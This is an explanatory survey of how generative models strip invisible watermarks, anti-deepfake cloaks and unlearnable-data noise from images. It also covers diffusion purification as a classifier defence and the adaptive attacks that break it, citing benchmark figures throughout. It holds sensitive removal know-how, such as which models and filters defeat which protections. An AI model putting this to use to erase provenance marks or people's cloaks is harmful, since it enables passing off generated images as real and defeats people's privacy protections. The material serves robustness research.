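# How ordinary generative models strip protective signals from images and sound

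## Hidden protective signals and the models that remove them

A hidden protective signal is a small change to a digital picture or sound recording that people do not notice but that affects software. AI companies use these signals to label what their systems produce. Artists and private individuals use them to disrupt attempts to imitate a style or manipulate a face, and data owners use them to make their data worthless for training. These uses all depend on the signal staying in the file. Researchers have found that the signal often disappears when the file passes through a generative model, which produces new pictures or sounds resembling its training data. They call this purification because the model redraws its input as natural data and small added signals are lost. A purifier is any model used this way, whether or not its developers intended it. Denoisers, upscalers, restoration tools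 and ordinary image editors can all act as purifiers.

UnGANable (2023) protects portraits against deepfake software built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. The software searches for the internal code that would make the GAN draw the face in a photograph, then alters that code to change the face. UnGANable adds a faint pattern, or cloak, that makes the search find the wrong code, so the GAN draws a different person. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, selected only portraits on which the cloak worked. Without adapting it to the cloak, they ran the portraits through Stable Diffusion 3, a general image model that anyone can download. The deepfake software had recovered the right identity in none of these portraits, but after the pass it did so in 77.8% of them. The portraits looked much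 as before, and were about as close to the untouched originals as the cloaked versions had been (31.5 decibels against 32.4, on a scale explained below).

UnGANable was an easy target, since a simple Gaussian blur already brought back the identity in 63% of the portraits. Generative purifiers matter more where blurring fails, as it did against a watermark called PRC that Pleimling and colleagues also tested. Blurring had no effect on the watermark's detection rate, while the image model FLUX cut it from 100% to about 26%. Pleimling and colleagues also point out that once a protected picture is on the web, its owner cannot improve the protection on copies that others have saved, while the models keep improving.

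### How small the change is

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the maker of a signal allows to any one of these values. A common budget is 8/255, which means that no value moves by more than 8 steps, or about 3% of the brightness range. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an original x and an altered copy x′ must satisfy

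max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 ≈ 0.031

where i runs over every value in the picture. The limit applies to each value separately, and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them, all of which may move. This is how a change that nobody sees can have a large effect on a model: the model combines a great many tiny nudges, and whoever computed the change made them all push the same way.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google's watermarking system, lists logos, pixel art and slow colour gradients among the images in which a watermark is hard to hide. It also explains that a more visible mark survives more handling and can carry more information, so every designer has to give up some strength to keep the mark invisible.

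### Who adds the signal, and who wants it gone

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that a detector can read but people cannot see. In SynthID, Google's system, one neural network (the encoder) adds the mark to a finished picture and another (the decoder) checks for it. A mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the user's account. The company that runs the image generator usually adds the mark, but *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that users may want to add their own marks to assert authorship or trace leaked copies. People who want to remove a mark include those hoping to pass off a generated picture as a photograph.

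Google has put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*), and OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao also use it. Google acknowledges in the detector's FAQ that heavy modification can degrade the signal and that no signal is completely robust (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

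A semantic watermark is embedded in the content or layout of a generated image, rather than added as a faint pattern on top of the pixels. One way to create it is to shape the random noise from which the generator starts, so that the mark becomes part of the composition.

A protective cloak, such as UnGANable's, is a signal that the owner of a picture or recording adds to stop others from copying, editing or recognising what is in it. The signal carries no message. An artist may cloak paintings before posting them, and a speaker may cloak a recording to prevent voice cloning. An imitator therefore wants to remove the cloak. The owner rarely knows which model the imitator will use, so they compute the cloak against a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and hope it also works against the imitator's model.

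Unlearnable examples are training data altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on clean data. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed "error-minimizing" noise for this purpose, with face recognition as a case study. A model learns by correcting its errors, so if the noise makes the error on a picture small from the start, the model has little to correct and learns almost nothing about the face. The data's owner adds this signal, and whoever collects the data for training wants to remove it.

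All these protections are related to the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that someone computes to make a model fail. The classic target is a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. A cloak is an adversarial perturbation that an owner uses for protection. When an attacker adds the perturbation instead, the classifier's operator wants it removed, so purification is a defence. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) developed it as one. A serious test of such a defence uses an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. A purifier cannot distinguish a hostile perturbation from a protective one, so improving the defence may well make cloaks easier to remove.

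### How the models redraw what they receive

A diffusion model is a generative model that its developers train to remove noise step by step. The forward process adds noise. Starting from a picture x, it produces ever noisier versions

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and αₜ falls from 1 (the clean picture) towards 0 (nothing but noise). During training, the developers add a known amount of noise to a clean picture and teach a network to estimate that noise from the result. The reverse process uses the network's estimates to take the noise away again, a little at a time. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. To edit or purify an existing one, it starts part of the way along: the user's software adds some noise to the picture, and the model removes it, filling in whatever the noise has covered with detail typical of its training data.

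Too little noise leaves the hidden signal in place, while too much wipes out the content as well, a trade-off that Nie and colleagues also analyse mathematically. Noise alone is often not enough to remove the signal. In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) added random noise to pictures carrying RivaGAN, a watermark that a neural network embeds and reads. The pictures became visibly grainy, yet the decoder still got about 94% of the bits right. A pattern spread across the whole picture can survive because random noise tends to average out over many pixels, so much of the damage to a mark like this has to come from the redrawing.

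Most current diffusion models also compress the picture with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The space of such lists is called the latent space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 picture become 16,384 numbers. The developers train the autoencoder first and then freeze it, and noise is added and removed in latent space, as Cao and colleagues explain. The rebuilt picture only approximates the original. The decoder has to fill in whatever the short list leaves out, so a faint pattern could easily be lost.

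Some evidence suggests that compression contributes. On the UnGANable portraits, Nie and colleagues' method, which works directly on pixels, restored 48% of identities, while the four latent-space models restored between 63% and 78%. But the latent-space models also differ from the pixel-based one in size, age and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression.

Upscalers and restoration models, by contrast, redraw their input because the task requires it. Many large pictures shrink to the same small one, so an upscaler has to choose among them, and it produces detail of the kind common in its training data. Developers typically train a restoration model on pairs of damaged and clean pictures to output the clean version, so it may remove a faint regular pattern that looks like damage. General editors do something similar without being asked. Yang and colleagues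 observed that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 brightened, sharpened or rebuilt pictures that arrived dark or blurry. A purifier doesn't have to be a diffusion model. Pleimling and colleagues also used GPT-4o's image generator, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the source image and the pieces before it.

### Measuring what is left

The main measure for watermarks is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. A detector gives each picture a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the picture counts as marked. Lowering the threshold catches more marked pictures but raises more false alarms on unmarked ones. To compare systems, researchers fix the false-alarm rate, often at 0.1%, and report the share of marked pictures that the detector still finds. The rate has to be low because detectors may check many files.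 Google's tools handle over a million SynthID checks a day, according to Constantin, and a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag a thousand of every million unmarked files. Very low rates are hard to verify. The PRC result above assumes one false alarm in 100,000, which is too rare to measure on that test's 500 pictures. Gowal and colleagues warn that rates calculated from assumed score distributions can mislead, and they rely on large collections of pictures instead.

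For marks with a payload, the bit error rate is the share of bits that the decoder reads wrongly. A rate of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Whether a mark can still be detected at a given error rate depends on the length of the message. Suppose a detector checks 64 bits against an expected string. An unmarked picture will match about 32 of them by chance, so keeping false alarms near 0.1% requires a threshold of roughly 45 matches. At a bit error rate of 0.41, a marked picture will match only about 38, and the detector will usually miss the mark. With 1,000 bits, the threshold would be about 550 and a marked picture would match about 590, so the mark would still be detectable at the same error rate. This assumes that bit errors are independent, which they may not be.

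Yang and colleagues measured the error rate of 0.41 after putting pictures carrying DwtDct, an older watermark, through Google's editor Nano Banana 2. The edited pictures still looked nearly identical to the originals. This protection was fragile too. BM3D, a conventional denoising filter with no generative model, did equal damage while staying closer to the original.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures how close two pictures are, pixel by pixel. With values between 0 and 1,

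PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding values. The unit is the decibel, and higher is closer. As a reference point, a picture in which every value had moved by the full 8/255 would score about 30 decibels against the original. Nano Banana 2's outputs also scored about 30, so the editor changed the pictures, on average, by about as much as a perturbation that used up the whole budget.

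PSNR is a poor measure of how a picture looks. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can lower the score sharply, though nobody would see the difference. GPT Image 2's outputs scored only about 17 decibels in the same study, yet they did best on automatic measures of how natural a picture looks. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR "with extreme caution" and rely on human raters to judge invisibility.

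### Why the signal might disappear

The usual explanation is that developers train these models on natural pictures, which contain no watermarks or cloaks, so nothing in the training rewards a model for reproducing one. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) offers the intuition that the denoiser treats a watermark as an "unnatural" residual and removes it even when the user doesn't intend that. Nie and colleagues hypothesize something similar about adversarial perturbations, and Pleimling and colleagues call their version an intuition. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the cases in the following sections test it.

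Yang and colleagues state a version of it precisely. Let b be the hidden bits, Z the editor's internal representation of the marked picture, and y the output. If the output depends on the bits only through Z, then

I(b; y) ≤ I(b; Z)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Information that is missing from Z cannot reappear in y. That much is a theorem. The crux is a separate assumption, that Z retains little about the bits beyond what the visible content already gives away, and outsiders cannot look inside a commercial editor to check.

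In their own measurements, the assumption seems to hold for some marks and not for others. Nano Banana 2 left DwtDct with an error rate of 0.41 but RivaGAN with only 0.12, although both patterns are equally foreign to natural pictures. Across three versions of Google's editor, the average error rate fell from 0.33 to 0.27 while PSNR rose from 20 to 30 decibels, so an editor that copies the picture more faithfully seems to copy more of the hidden signal too. Pleimling and colleagues, however, found that newer and larger models removed protections more effectively, which fits the hypothesis better.

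Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved perturbed pictures further from the clean originals, contrary to a related belief that it brings them back towards those originals. They perturbed small photographs within a budget of 8/255 and purified them with diffusion models. The largest difference from the original in any single value rose from 0.031 before purification to between 0.24 and 0.32 after it, depending on the sampling method. But when they held the model's internal random noise fixed and fed it many slightly different versions of one picture, the outputs formed a cluster with about a quarter of the original radius. The purifier had moved every version to nearly the same new place, removing most of the difference between them.

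If watermarks behave like the perturbations in that experiment, the difference between a marked and an unmarked copy should shrink in the same way. It need not vanish, and a decoder searching for a known pattern might still detect the watermark from a quarter of the original difference. Liu and Wei also found that the shrinking mainly affects changes that lead away from natural pictures. Changes that turn one natural picture into another largely survive, which is a reason to expect semantic watermarks to survive better than faint patterns in the pixels.

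## Diffusion purification as a defence for image classifiers

Researchers first developed purification to protect AI systems from pictures altered to fool them. A typical classifier correctly labels about 95% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range, the classifier gets almost none of them right. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked pictures. This takes a lot of computation, and the classifier learns to resist mainly the kind of attack it has seen. In a comparison by Nie and colleagues, a classifier trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value got 49% of pictures right under that kind of attack, but only 4.8% when the attacker slightly warped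 the pictures instead.

In principle, purification avoids both problems. The defender leaves the classifier alone and puts a generative model in front of it, which cleans every incoming picture without knowing what kind of attack to expect. Defense-GAN (2018) used a GAN to produce a clean picture close to the incoming one, and PixelDefend (2018) used an autoregressive model for the same purpose. Other early defences relied on ordinary processing such as JPEG compression, which helped only against small perturbations, according to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

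Early generative purifiers did badly once attackers took them into account. Nie and colleagues collected figures showing that a classifier using PixelDefend was 95% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 9% accurate on attacked ones. They also built purifiers from newer GANs and tested them on a classifier that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The best of these reached 75% accuracy under attack, compared with about 90% for a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues attribute the older purifiers' weakness to the generative models they used, because GANs tend to miss some of the variety in their training data, and some other models produce poor images or too little randomness.

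### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model exactly as its developers trained it. Let xₐ = x + δ be the attacked picture, where x is the clean picture and δ the perturbation. The defender chooses a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise) and applies the forward process from the previous section, with the same α and ε, in a single step:

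x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

The reverse process then works back from t* to 0. It adds a little fresh noise at each step, so two runs on the same picture give slightly different results. The classifier labels the resulting image.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1, which makes α(t*) about 0.9 under the usual noise schedule for these models. Pixel values inside the model run from −1 to 1, so a full-budget perturbation shifts each value by about 0.06. The noise typically shifts it by 0.32, five times as much.

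### Two theorems and the choice of noise level

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One concerns the whole population of pictures. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to level t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked pictures after the same treatment. Then

∂D(pₜ ‖ qₜ) / ∂t ≤ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an observer could tell samples of one distribution from samples of the other. So noise never makes clean and attacked pictures easier to tell apart, and with enough of it they become practically indistinguishable.

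This leaves open how much noise is enough, and t* = 0.1 is probably too little. Noise at that level hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose the perturbation uses its full budget on all of them. An observer who knew both the clean picture and the perturbation's pattern could add up the weak evidence from every value, and the pattern would then stand out from the noise by about ten standard deviations.

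The other theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can end up from the clean one. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

where γ grows with the noise level t*, C depends on the number of pixel values and on how high the probability has to be, and Cₛ reflects an assumed cap on the size of the network's output. At t* = 0 the last two terms vanish and only the perturbation remains, because no purification has taken place. Both terms grow as the defender adds noise.

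In the proof, noising shrinks the picture and its perturbation by a factor of e^(−γ), and the reverse process scales both up again by e^γ. Without the network's estimates, the perturbation would return at full size with amplified noise added. Only those estimates can remove the perturbation or the noise, but the proof treats them only as a possible error of up to γ · Cₛ. The bound therefore includes the damage that noise does but not its benefit. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, its middle term alone is about 27, while the perturbation's length ‖δ‖ is at most 3.5. The bound is thus compatible with Liu and Wei's finding that purified pictures lie further from the originals than the attacked ones did.

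Together the theorems describe a trade-off between removing the signal and keeping the content. A higher t* brings clean and attacked pictures closer together but loosens the bound on how far the purified picture can be from the original. Neither theorem gives the best t*, so Nie and colleagues looked for it by experiment. When they raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures under one type of attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.0% to 89.0%. With still more noise, accuracy on attacked pictures also falls, because the classifier can no longer recognise what they show. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

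### The results of 2022

DiffPure looked like a clear advance. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, it beat the best comparable adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it beat them by up to 7.68 points at a budget of 4/255. The classifier behind DiffPure got 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right. DiffPure also coped with attacks of different kinds, including the warping that had defeated the adversarially trained classifier. Under that attack, 55% of pictures were classified correctly with DiffPure, compared with 4.8% for the adversarially trained classifier.

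The attacks took a lot of computation, so Nie and colleagues ran them on a random sample of 512 images from each dataset. At 70% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Diffusion purification's lead over adversarial training was not much larger than that, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable because both defences were tested on the same images.

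DiffPure was also slow. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that it took about 80 seconds to process a batch of 32 ImageNet pictures on a data-centre graphics card.

### Computing an attack through the purifier

An attacker normally finds a perturbation by following gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error. The attacker moves all the values slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. If a purifier processes the image before the classifier does, the attacker has to compute the gradient through both. Otherwise the attacker is optimising the perturbation for an image that the classifier never receives.

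Calculating gradients through DiffPure is hard. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that the purifier applies a deep network hundreds of times, which makes a chain of thousands of layers. Gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through the chain, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than is available. The purifier also adds random noise, so a gradient that is right for one run may be wrong for the next. Attackers therefore average gradients over several runs.

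Nie and colleagues had tried to run a proper adaptive attack using the adjoint method, which saves memory by recovering the gradient from a second equation that is solved numerically. The gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver's errors were weakening the attack. They replaced the long chain of denoising steps with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and computed gradients directly through it. DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images dropped from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%, which showed that its lead over adversarial training had depended on weak attacks. GDMP, a related purifier that uses the incoming image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Its earlier score came from an attack that used a simple stand-in for the purifier when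 calculating gradients.

Kang and colleagues kept the full chain, but saved memory by storing only the intermediate pictures and recomputing one segment at a time. Their attack also tried to push the denoising off course at many points along the chain, so it didn't rely only on a signal from the end. Accuracy was more than 20 points lower on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet than under the best earlier attacks. *ADBM* (2024) also describes the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient. Its own attack used full gradients and was run three times on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures.

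The scoring was also flawed. Most studies purified the finished attack image once and recorded whether the classifier labelled it correctly. But the result is partly random, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *DiffHammer* that a single try understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dealt with both problems. They found several mistakes in earlier gradient code, including one where rounding could make the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. They then scored each picture on several purified copies (ten for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet). A strict score counts the defence as beaten if the classifier gets any copy wrong, and a more generous one uses a vote across the classifier's labels for the copies. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the classifier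 got right. The last column covers a different kind of attack, explained below.

| Purifier, pictures and classifier | Every copy right | Majority right | Majority right, low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 7.03% | 16.8% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
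| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

These figures come from 256 images per dataset, so scores near 40% have a margin of error of about six points. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that this is too imprecise to rank attacks that differ by only a point or two. The overall drop in scores, however, is many times larger.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoiser is a neural network with its own weaknesses, and an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it, step by step, into producing a picture that the classifier misreads. People had previously thought of the purifier as a fixed filter that always returns natural pictures, so that an attacker could only try to slip something past it. Kassis and colleagues state their explanation as a theorem and say that it refutes the case for diffusion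 purification. That seems too strong, because the theorem describes what the attack optimises and doesn't imply that the attack must succeed, although the experiments show that it usually does. The explanation also fits the proof behind DiffPure's distance bound, where only the network's estimates could remove a perturbation. If an attacker can corrupt those estimates, nothing else in the procedure will remove the perturbation.

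MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the incoming picture only to steer the denoising. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Gradients could reach the input only through the steering, and common software doesn't compute them there by default. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the original test had no meaningful gradients. When the gradients through the steering were included, the strict score was 2.73% and the majority score was about 26%.

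### Why low-frequency changes get through

With voting, a fair share of the pictures were still classified correctly. An ordinary perturbation changes each pixel more or less independently of its neighbours. DiffPure's noise does the same, so on many runs it masks enough of the pattern for the classifier to label the picture correctly. A low-frequency change varies slowly across the picture, for example as a faint shift in brightness over a whole region.

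Averaging explains much of the difference. At t* = 0.1 the noise on a single value is about 0.32, but averaged over a block of 8 by 8 pixels it shrinks to 0.04, so a shift of 0.06 across the whole block is larger than the noise. The denoiser is also unlikely to remove such a shift, because natural pictures contain many gentle changes in brightness and colour. This is consistent with Liu and Wei's result that purification mostly preserves changes that lead from one natural picture to another.

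Kassis and colleagues produced changes of this kind by adapting a technique from earlier work on image watermarks, again using gradients through the purifier. Accuracy fell to almost nothing even under majority voting (with 128 copies for CIFAR-10), as the last column of the table shows.

However, Kassis and colleagues limited the attack by a perceptual measure, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, instead of by the 8/255 budget. Single pixel values can therefore change by more than 8 steps. They argue that earlier work had established their limit as imperceptible. A defender could fairly object that DiffPure was tested under a different limit in 2022, but this matters little for a real system, because an attacker has no reason to keep to a per-pixel limit if people don't notice the change.

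Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 against two defences: a version of DiffPure built on a newer diffusion model, and a purifier that denoises in one step. Both defences had a success rate of 0.0%, but the test used only 64 pictures, in three trials. Zero out of 64 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, so the result is consistent with the 3% that Kassis and colleagues found but does not show that the defences fail every time.

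### New purifiers, and how hard anyone has tried to break them

Several groups have since proposed stronger purifiers. Their scores are hard to compare because the attacks differ so much.

TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, adjusts the incoming picture little by little towards a target, which it recalculates as it goes. To build the target, the diffusion model denoises the picture at two noise levels. The low level gives a detailed version u₁ that may retain some of the perturbation, and the high level gives a smoother version u₂ that retains less of everything. The target is

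u₂ + g · (u₁ − u₂)

where g sets how much detail to restore. The best results against perturbations with a limit per pixel value came at g = 1.5, which overshoots the detailed version.

Plain TARO correctly classified 88.27% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient, but only 71.09% of 128 images under an AutoAttack test that followed the whole procedure. Part of the gap may come from the change of attack and sample, but it resembles what happened to DiffPure. A variant called TARO-2-AA did much better, at 87.50%. It adds a model, trained on examples of attacks, that estimates whether the difference between the incoming and cleaned images looks like a perturbation. This gives up some of purification's original appeal, since the defender again has to anticipate the attack.

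TARO-2-AA is also the only version of TARO that Wesego and Rooshenas tested against the low-frequency attack. It scored 90.10% on the 64 pictures, compared with 0.0%. But their attack averaged over 20 runs of the purifier, while Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10, so a more thorough attack might lower the score.

*AMRM-Pure* starts from models that learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. Dou and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too faint to see can ruin the filling-in, because the model begins to draw on the wrong patches. Their purifier therefore makes small changes to the incoming picture until the model can fill in the gaps well again. They tested it on 512 pictures with five random seeds, using an adaptive attack with exact gradients. The best variant, also tuned with the classifier's own training objective, got 62.13% of attacked CIFAR-10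 pictures right. Without the tuning it got 50.57%, while DiffPure, with a larger classifier, got 42.20% in the same comparison. These results are lower than TARO's 88.27%, but they come from a more demanding test. They still apply only to perturbations within a pixel budget, and the low-frequency attack is not bound by one.

A defender can also purify an image with super-resolution, by discarding fine detail, where much of an ordinary perturbation sits, and using an upscaler to generate new detail. Dai and colleagues warn that conventional upscalers reuse the pixels of the small picture and so can carry the perturbation into the large one. Their method first blurs the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, then uses the blurred picture to guide a diffusion model that starts from noise. It needs only 15 denoising steps and runs about 44 times faster, on average, than existing diffusion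 defences. Researchers have also tried adding noise and then upscaling on cloaked artworks, which a later section covers.

Dai and colleagues report 80.86% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and 66.87% on ImageNet at 4/255. But their attack was not fully adaptive. Their implementation of the blur blocked gradients, so they computed gradients through the diffusion model only. The blur just averages neighbouring pixels, which makes its gradient very easy to compute, and an attacker would rewrite that step. Until someone tests such an attack, the 80.86% is weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. A low-frequency change would also pass through a small blur almost intact.

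### Perturbations that ignore the purifier

The re-evaluations do not affect another result from 2022. Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against perturbations that they had computed against the classifier alone, as if there were no purifier. These reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. With DiffPure, its accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as the 89.02% it scored on clean pictures that had also gone through DiffPure. On ImageNet, the figures were 67.01% for attacked pictures and 67.79% for clean ones. DiffPure therefore almost completely removes the effect of perturbations computed without regard to it, although it fails against those computed through it.

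A protective signal computed against one purifier may not survive another, as an experiment by Wesego and Rooshenas suggests. They took the low-frequency changes that had reduced accuracy with the newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% and passed the same pictures through TARO-2-AA. The classifier then got 94.7% of them right, even though both purifiers used the same diffusion model. TARO-2-AA also has an extra model trained on attacks, so another purifier might have done worse. But an owner has to choose a signal before publishing a picture, and someone who wants to remove it can then pick a purifier that the owner did not plan for.

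## Training data made unlearnable and made learnable again

A collector of unlearnable data moves after the owner, and has to clean the pictures only once before training as usual.

The owner faces an optimisation problem with two levels, which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, write in roughly this form:

choose δ to maximise E[ℓ(f_θ*(x), y)]

where θ* minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), and no value in δᵢ exceeds the budget

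In the lower line, the collector trains a classifier f, with weights θ, on the altered pictures and obtains the weights θ*. Each xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its correct label, which the owner leaves alone, and δᵢ is the owner's change to the picture. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. In the upper line, the owner wants the trained weights θ* to produce the highest possible average loss on clean pictures x that the classifier is later given.

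Nobody solves this problem exactly for a large network, because every adjustment to δ changes the outcome of the training run. Owners use easier substitutes instead.

### A false cue, or the wrong features

Error-minimising noise replaces the tug-of-war with a single goal:

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) over both θ and δ

The owner alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise, both to reduce the same training loss. The noise becomes a faint pattern that indicates the label. A network trained on these pictures can predict the labels from the pattern alone, so it learns little about what cats or ships look like and fails on clean pictures, which lack the pattern.

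Adversarial poisons mislead the network differently. In targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), the owner might perturb a picture of a dog until a trained classifier labels it a cat. The published label remains "dog", so a new network learns to connect cat-like features with dogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network's accuracy falls to about 8%. This fits the explanation, because a network that had learned nothing would get about 10% by guessing.

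Some owners don't use a surrogate model. Linearly separable perturbations (LSP) are smooth coloured blocks that differ by class, and the one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives good evidence for the false-cue account. Yu, Wang and colleagues estimated the hidden patterns in six protected versions of CIFAR-10, added the estimates to clean training pictures and trained new classifiers on the result. These classifiers correctly labelled 10% to 29% of clean test pictures but 91% to 100% of the original protected pictures, so they had evidently learned to classify pictures by the hidden patterns.

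### How much accuracy comes back

AVATAR, a method by Dolatabadi and colleagues, applies DiffPure's noising and denoising to the entire training set. The collector then trains an ordinary classifier on the cleaned pictures.

Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, purify each picture several times with less noise per pass. They also steer the denoising so that the picture doesn't drift. An unguided diffusion model draws each next version of the picture from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their joint-conditional method moves the mean to

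μ − σ² · (λ₁∇D₁ + λ₂∇D₂)

where D₁ is the pixel difference between the picture in progress and an equally noisy copy of the protected picture, D₂ is a neural network's estimate of the visible difference, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each one counts. The gradients ∇ point towards larger differences, so subtracting them pulls the picture towards the protected one. This may look self-defeating, since the protected picture contains the pattern. But the owner made the pattern too faint to affect either measure much, so the steering mostly preserves the content.

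The table shows how accurately ResNet-18, a common mid-sized classifier, labels clean CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on a fully protected set. It covers these methods and the autoencoder of Yu and colleagues, explained below. The budget is 8/255, except for LSP, which limits the overall length of the change instead. The classifier scores about 95% when trained on clean data.

| Treatment of the protected data | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | TAP | LSP |
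|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 20.5% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| JPEG compression | 84.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 49.2% | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| AVATAR | 91.0% | 88.5% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| Joint-conditional purification | 93.1% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Rate-constrained autoencoder | 91.4% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

The JPEG and AVATAR rows come from Dolatabadi and colleagues, the last row from Yu and colleagues, and the others from Jiang and colleagues. Differences of a point or two between rows may reflect the training set-up more than the method.

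JPEG compression is surprisingly effective, removing nearly all of the protection in the first three columns. It lowers accuracy to 85.0% even when the training pictures are clean, so the remaining loss is damage to the pictures themselves. Turning the pictures grey works even better against error-minimising noise, giving 92.1%, which is higher than AVATAR, but it gives only 9.6% against TAP. Simple filters therefore defeat many of these protections, but a collector has to know which filter suits which protection. With a generative purifier, the collector doesn't have to guess, and the pictures are damaged less. AVATAR scores 90.2% on clean pictures, and by that baseline it too removes most protections almost completely.

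However, AVATAR led JPEG by only 2.1 points when Yu and colleagues ran their own tests on eight protections. JPEG averaged 82.6%, AVATAR 84.7% and their own autoencoder 90.0%.

Adversarial training works on some of these protections because it teaches the network to ignore small patterns. Robust error-minimising noise was designed to withstand adversarial training, and it did so in tests by Jiang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 categories), where adversarial training reached 59.3% accuracy against the robust noise and 59.1% against the ordinary kind. How well the robust noise works seems to depend on how people run the training.

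AVATAR is less effective against LSP than against the other protections in the table. LSP's coloured blocks vary slowly across the picture, much like the low-frequency changes that DiffPure failed to remove in the previous section. Yu and colleagues also tested stronger protections. When they allowed LSP four times the usual length, AVATAR restored accuracy to only 41.7%, compared with 86.4% for the autoencoder. Against TAP at twice the usual budget, AVATAR reached 89.4% and the autoencoder 90.6%.

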